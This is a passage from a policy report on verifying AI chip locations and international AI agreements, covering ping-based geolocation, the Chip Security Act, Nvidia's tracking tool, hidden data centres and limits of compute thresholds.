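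Slow internet routes can make the method useless. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. Halving 356 milliseconds and multiplying by 200 kilometres per millisecond gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the result doesn't rule out any location.

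Short distances are also difficult. The Russian territory of Kaliningrad is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland. A landmark in Gdansk could show that a chip is not in Kaliningrad only if the chip's reply arrived within one millisecond. IAPS therefore expected a few landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but thought that parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for every major city.

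### Cheating the timing

Deliberately delaying replies does not help a smuggler who has to prove that a chip is outside China. A delay only increases the maximum distance at which the chip could be, and the regulator can treat every slow reply as a failure.

Delaying replies is more useful against a regulator who wants to know a chip's exact location. In earlier research that IAPS cites, attackers moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Other researchers shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres by manipulating a third of the landmarks. An owner could also rent private optical cable, known as dark fibre, to reply faster than ordinary internet traffic would allow, which would mislead a regulator who had based the expected times on that traffic. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between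 $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a government could easily afford.

To make such tricks harder, IAPS recommended combining pings with a central register of chips, and credited the register to Shavit and Baker. Smugglers would then have to obtain chips already registered to a location near where they meant to use them. The credit documents influence only on the register. The timing method comes largely from research on whether cloud companies keep customers' data in the country they promised.

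Avellar and Grunewald note that pings also give limited visibility into chips that are not yet running, such as those in transit or in a warehouse. If a chip disappears before anyone installs it, the regulator sees only that it has never replied.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. CSIS says the bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories and would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that the Commerce Department would have to study further security methods.

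Legislators then loosened the main requirement. A July 2025 edit, shown in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline for location checks from 180 days after enactment to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department could satisfy this by requiring pings or another method, such as periodic audits at the customer's site.

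Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. Shavit made his inspections random for a similar reason. The bill would allow random audits but not require them.

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December. By early December the Act had not become law.

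Bills don't usually cite research, so the Act's text cannot show where its sponsors got the idea. IAPS connects Shavit to the wider debate about location, but cites him for the register rather than the pings. The only link between his proposal and the Act is therefore the shared idea that governments should be able to keep track of chips after sale.

### Cost and feasibility

IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later figures are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* puts the cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. Even the top figure is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department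 agency that enforces export controls.

The most detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods. One researcher told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

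CSET nevertheless warned that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and have received too little attention from policymakers. One is imprecision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles for the checks' accuracy at best. That is usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building.

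Researchers also disagree about one of the alternatives, mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, and rate this method as highly effective. Shavit had similarly suggested that owners ship sampled chips to a neutral site. CSET concluded that mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software fell short of its standards, mainly because they were not secure enough. Only pings and physical visits met all four of its criteria for a method: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

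The chip industry's public position was more negative. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him that they could of course track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

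Foster has an interest in the bill, so Nvidia's own software is better evidence. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia said it would make its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for companies outside the US that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records are used in BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

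Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible. It doesn't show that tracking works against smugglers, because it has mostly covered chips whose owners chose to use it. It covers 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and a seller that checks its own customers has such a conflict.

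### Replica servers

Physical inspection can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the case, the servers had already left for China when inspectors came to check them. The defendants had allegedly replaced the servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm that represented the site.

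An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' credentials in advance and that inspectors check them on arrival, look for altered stickers, and test that the equipment works. Shavit's proposal would probably have caught these replicas, because it also requires inspectors to read the hashes stored on the chip, and a dummy has none. Requesting a signed reply to a ping would also expose a dummy. However, both checks require a chip with the right firmware or keys, while a visual inspection works on any server already in use.

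### Back doors and stolen keys

The main security objection is that a built-in reporting function could become a back door for governments or a target for hackers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and said in August that they should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

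The episode also shows how American companies could lose sales because of tracking. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim was to preserve American leadership in AI. Foreign buyers who suspect that a chip sends information to the US government have a reason to look for another supplier, even if they are wrong.

Supporters of the bill reply that it rules out the features Nvidia fears, and Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). So the Act wouldn't require Nvidia to install a kill switch, but the passage doesn't prohibit one. Foster has said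 he intends to propose a stricter law under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

Supporters have a better case on privacy. A ping shows the regulator only that a particular chip is within a certain distance of a landmark. As Transformer explains, it does not reveal exactly where the chip is or what data the chip is processing. But hackers might still exploit a flaw in the reporting software, even if its messages contained nothing sensitive.

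The method also works only if chips can keep their keys secret, a problem that IAPS acknowledged and left to other research. Without the key, a smuggler who places a decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur has to forward every ping to the real chip in China and wait for its signature, and the delay reveals the deception. If the smuggler has the key, the decoy can sign the reply itself and answer as quickly as a chip in Kuala Lumpur would. The chip is in its owner's possession, so the method has the same weakness that led Shavit to distrust remote attestation.

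Researchers in 2026 have been exploring hardware fingerprints as another way to identify chips. A fingerprint relies on small physical differences between chips of the same model, which are harder for a thief to copy than a key. A regulator would still need a trustworthy measurement of each chip before sale, and the fingerprint would have to stay recognisable as the chip aged.

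## Checking international agreements, and who holds the power to check

Checking a rival state is harder than checking a company at home, because a state that wants to cheat can enlist its chipmakers, data centres and intelligence services. It also tests two of Shavit's assumptions that better hardware cannot guarantee: that dangerous models need large training runs on specialised chips, and that chip owners and states consent to the checks.

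### What later plans kept

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite Shavit for one part of their plan, which is to rerun some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Each data centre would first declare what its chips had done. The Verifier would rerun samples of that work, and the data centre would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. The data centre would therefore have to account for nearly everything it did, which is more demanding than Shavit's scheme, where inspectors need only one chip with an incriminating snapshot.

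*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of Shavit's design. It cites Shavit on the kinds of rules a Verifier can enforce, on leaving small-scale computing alone, and on random sampling, rerunning and trusted clusters. These citations document Shavit's influence, though within a small circle, since Shavit had thanked three of the paper's five authors for their advice in 2023.

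Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden large numbers of chips. Shavit's design has a part for each task, but a rational Prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so excellent transcripts can't make up for a poor chip directory.

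*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Its plan includes cryptographic proof of training, on-chip checks and a chip registry, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). These measures resemble parts of Shavit's proposal, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they came from it.

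The plan that relies least on chips deals with research rather than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible measures, only five of which concern the use of declared chips. He cites Shavit among several sources for such checks. He looks beyond them because much research needs very little compute. Developers used fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

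Chip monitoring still has a use in his plan. A group that secretly discovers a better training method will probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors, or software acting for them, could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods.

### Why they look beyond the chip

Baker and colleagues think that functions built into AI chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But the same chip would then have to do the work and report on it, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to favour speed over security. Hardware flaws also usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

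Separate devices avoid some of these problems because operators can attach them to existing machines, and designers can build them for security alone. Baker and colleagues propose power meters as well as network taps. The Verifier would estimate how much electricity the declared work should have used and compare that with the meter reading. A much higher reading would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work.

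Power readings are imprecise, however, so a small training run could go undetected within the margin of error. Greater precision might require a separate sensor for each chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. The most thorough network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips.

Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence don't depend on any of this equipment. They rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A state that wanted to defeat the chip checks would need still more people, for example to alter a chip's design or tamper with its casing, and any of them might talk. Intelligence agencies, unlike Shavit's inspectors, can also work without the Prover's cooperation.

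It is unclear how reliable these methods would be, since a determined state could use a small, loyal and closely watched team. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, after which a secret project may need computing power but few human experts. Interviews and whistleblower schemes would then reveal less, and the Verifier would again depend on finding the chips.

### Hidden data centres

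In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. They credit Shavit for the ideas of rerunning declared workloads and proof of training and, with others, for the idea of tracking chips from the factory. They conclude that as better algorithms reduce the compute a violation requires, governments could still monitor known chips and track new ones, at greater cost, but would lose the ability to find hidden ones.

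Their figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch located the facilities housing only about 3 million chips (15%), though it was looking only for large sites. The ownership figure matters more for Shavit's proposal, because an owner can send a sampled chip to a neutral site without revealing where it came from.

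Neither paper applies Shavit's inspection formula to this stock, so this calculation is new. It assumes a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasting a year, 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, monthly inspections and a 90% chance of detection. The run would need about 317 H100s. If the stock is equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, the Verifier would have to make about 154,000 inspections a year. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 154 inspectors.

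Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips" but measure facilities in H100-equivalents, and they do not state which unit the total uses. If it counts physical chips that are on average twice as fast as an H100, the number of inspections doubles. A lower limit on training also requires more inspections. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Aaron Scher and others proposed in a 2025 draft agreement would require about ten times as many.

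More importantly, the calculation assumes that every chip is in the directory. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A Prover could carry out the 10²⁵ FLOP run on 317 of those, and inspectors would not find it however many registered chips they checked.

A Verifier might instead try to find the building. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of three sizes. The last column shows how much training each could do in a year, using Shavit's figure for an H100 at full use.

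| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

Satellites can usually pick out the largest data centres if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is thin, because it comes from one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site of 1,000 H100s, which looks much like any commercial building from above, could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in under four months. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that deliberate concealment would hide sites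 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

This supports Scher and Thiergart's choice to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. But tracking new chips does nothing about chips already hidden when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that strict tracking could keep new chips within the system today, since so few factories make them. They consider only what is technically possible, though, and smugglers are already evading existing controls.

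### Ways around a compute threshold

Even a complete directory would be of limited use if dangerous models no longer needed large training runs. Ansari reviews several ways this could happen. The most general is that developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same ability with less compute. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover many more harmless users. According to one study Ansari cites, thresholds low enough to catch dangerous small models would significantly disrupt academic and business work.

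In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one. Ansari describes a company that trains a teacher above the legal threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that falls below the threshold. The company could evade a law that applies only to models on sale, but not Shavit's scheme, because training the teacher would leave snapshots even if the model was never released. The scheme would miss a developer who distilled somebody else's lawful model, since there would be no large forbidden run to find. It would also miss most fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

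Distributed training divides a run among distant sites. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the machines in one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. This seriously weakens verification methods that search for large data centres or rely on reports from individual cloud companies. It affects Shavit's framework less, because he noted that it still applies when a run spans several data centres, provided that all the chips keep logs. However, a Prover could combine many small sites that the Verifier has never found. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

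They also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of users' questions and answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to be on site, but they would not have to see any code.

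Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model that generates a long chain of reasoning, or picks the best of many answers, can do things that one would not expect from its training compute. Shavit suggested in a footnote that chips could also take snapshots of weights during use. These would help show which model a chip was running, but not what people were asking it to do. Scher adds that running a capable model takes relatively few chips, so a Verifier would need to monitor virtually all chips to be confident that nobody was using such a model for banned research.

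The usual reply is that the largest training runs still stand out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Scher notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so frontier researchers still need big clusters to test them. Baker and colleagues found that developers still needed thousands of chips despite efficiency gains such as those of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

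This is a good reason to expect the newest abilities to appear first in large runs, but it doesn't show that they will always need large runs. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On that view, Shavit's first premise has to hold for only a few years after each advance, provided governments use those years well.

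### Three kinds of consent

Shavit called his framework "fundamentally non-coercive", yet he also wrote that refusing the checks would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. How freely the Prover (the party being checked) consents depends heavily on who it is.

His description fits a state that signs a treaty. The state can negotiate the rules, inspect its rivals in return and withdraw if the agreement no longer serves its interests. Others may still put pressure on it. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. The punishments they list for a serious violation range from sanctions to cyber or military attack, though they hope the threat would make such measures unnecessary.

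A company has no comparable choice under domestic law, because it can't withdraw from its own country's law, and Shavit expected regulators to impose civil and criminal penalties. Its protection comes from legal limits on what the government may demand. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) discuss Shavit's on-chip proposal and compare it with the 2016 dispute over a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI demanded that Apple give it access to the phone, and Apple challenged its right to make that demand. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the case, so the question of whether the government could compel Apple remained open.

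Bernabei and colleagues recommend that firmware collect little information, such as weight snapshots or whether a run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. A threshold alert might satisfy this limit. Shavit's full scheme satisfies it less easily, because the transcript includes the data. The trusted cluster would keep that data from the inspectors, but the law would still have to compel the company to load it. Bernabei and colleagues ask whether such demands would violate privacy or proprietary rights, but they do not work out how constitutional limits on searches would apply.

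International inspections would need their own legal limits. Scher suggests that inspectors get search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. This would give the host country some protection against foreign overreach and make it harder for local officials to warn the suspect.

A foreign company buying American chips has the weakest position. It has signed no treaty and has no vote in the country that writes the export rules. It can reject the conditions of sale only by refusing to buy, and it has few other sources of the most advanced chips. Nvidia, for example, plans to make its tracking tool compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission thought President Biden's 2023 order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign development.

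Foreign buyers might accept monitoring if they would otherwise get no chips at all. Shavit hoped that chipmakers could resume sales to restricted countries once governments could verify how buyers used the chips. However, rules that are too harsh may encourage other countries to make their own chips, and Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which excessively strict export controls do so. This would weaken the concentrated supply chain that chip tracking depends on.

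### Overreach and remote shutdown

A system built to find dangerous training runs could also be used for other purposes. Bernabei and colleagues ask whether the FBI or another agency should be able to put chip logs into a national database of who uses chips and where. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. His list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and polygraph tests, though he has reservations about the tests' reliability. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because they could be abused. Shavit's hashes and trusted clusters, which protect company secrets, would not protect employees under questioning.

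Shavit's main safeguard against overreach was to leave personal computers and small-scale training alone. Baker and colleagues keep that limit, and suggest that the threshold for monitoring could rise to hundreds of thousands of chips. Other proposals would set it lower, including the 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and others, which would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Personal computers would still be exempt, but many university laboratories would not. The exemption is therefore least secure when small amounts of compute become dangerous, which is the situation that worries supporters most.

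Remote shutdown raises a sharper conflict over sovereignty. If a few chip-producing states could disable chips abroad, every importing country would depend on their goodwill. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a country's reactors, and considers the political objection to remote shutdown more serious than the technical one.

Shavit's scheme mostly avoids the problem because it only detects violations. The exception is a version in which the chip sends its hashes to a server instead of storing them, and has to wait for the server to acknowledge each one before it resumes work. Whoever runs the server could stop the chip by not replying. Storing the hashes on the chip removes that power, but it requires sending someone to read them.

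Some designs, such as flexHEG, include a shutdown function. For these, requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments would prevent one country from acting alone. But if chips need regular approval to keep running, a few governments could stop them by withholding approval. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a party fails to respond.

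Baker and colleagues offer an alternative in which the Prover's own chips would issue the licences that its other chips need to keep running. The Verifier would monitor every licence request but could not refuse any. An undeclared data centre would therefore have to reveal itself to get a licence. Someone might still sabotage the chips that issue the licences, so the Prover would need to keep spares in secure places.
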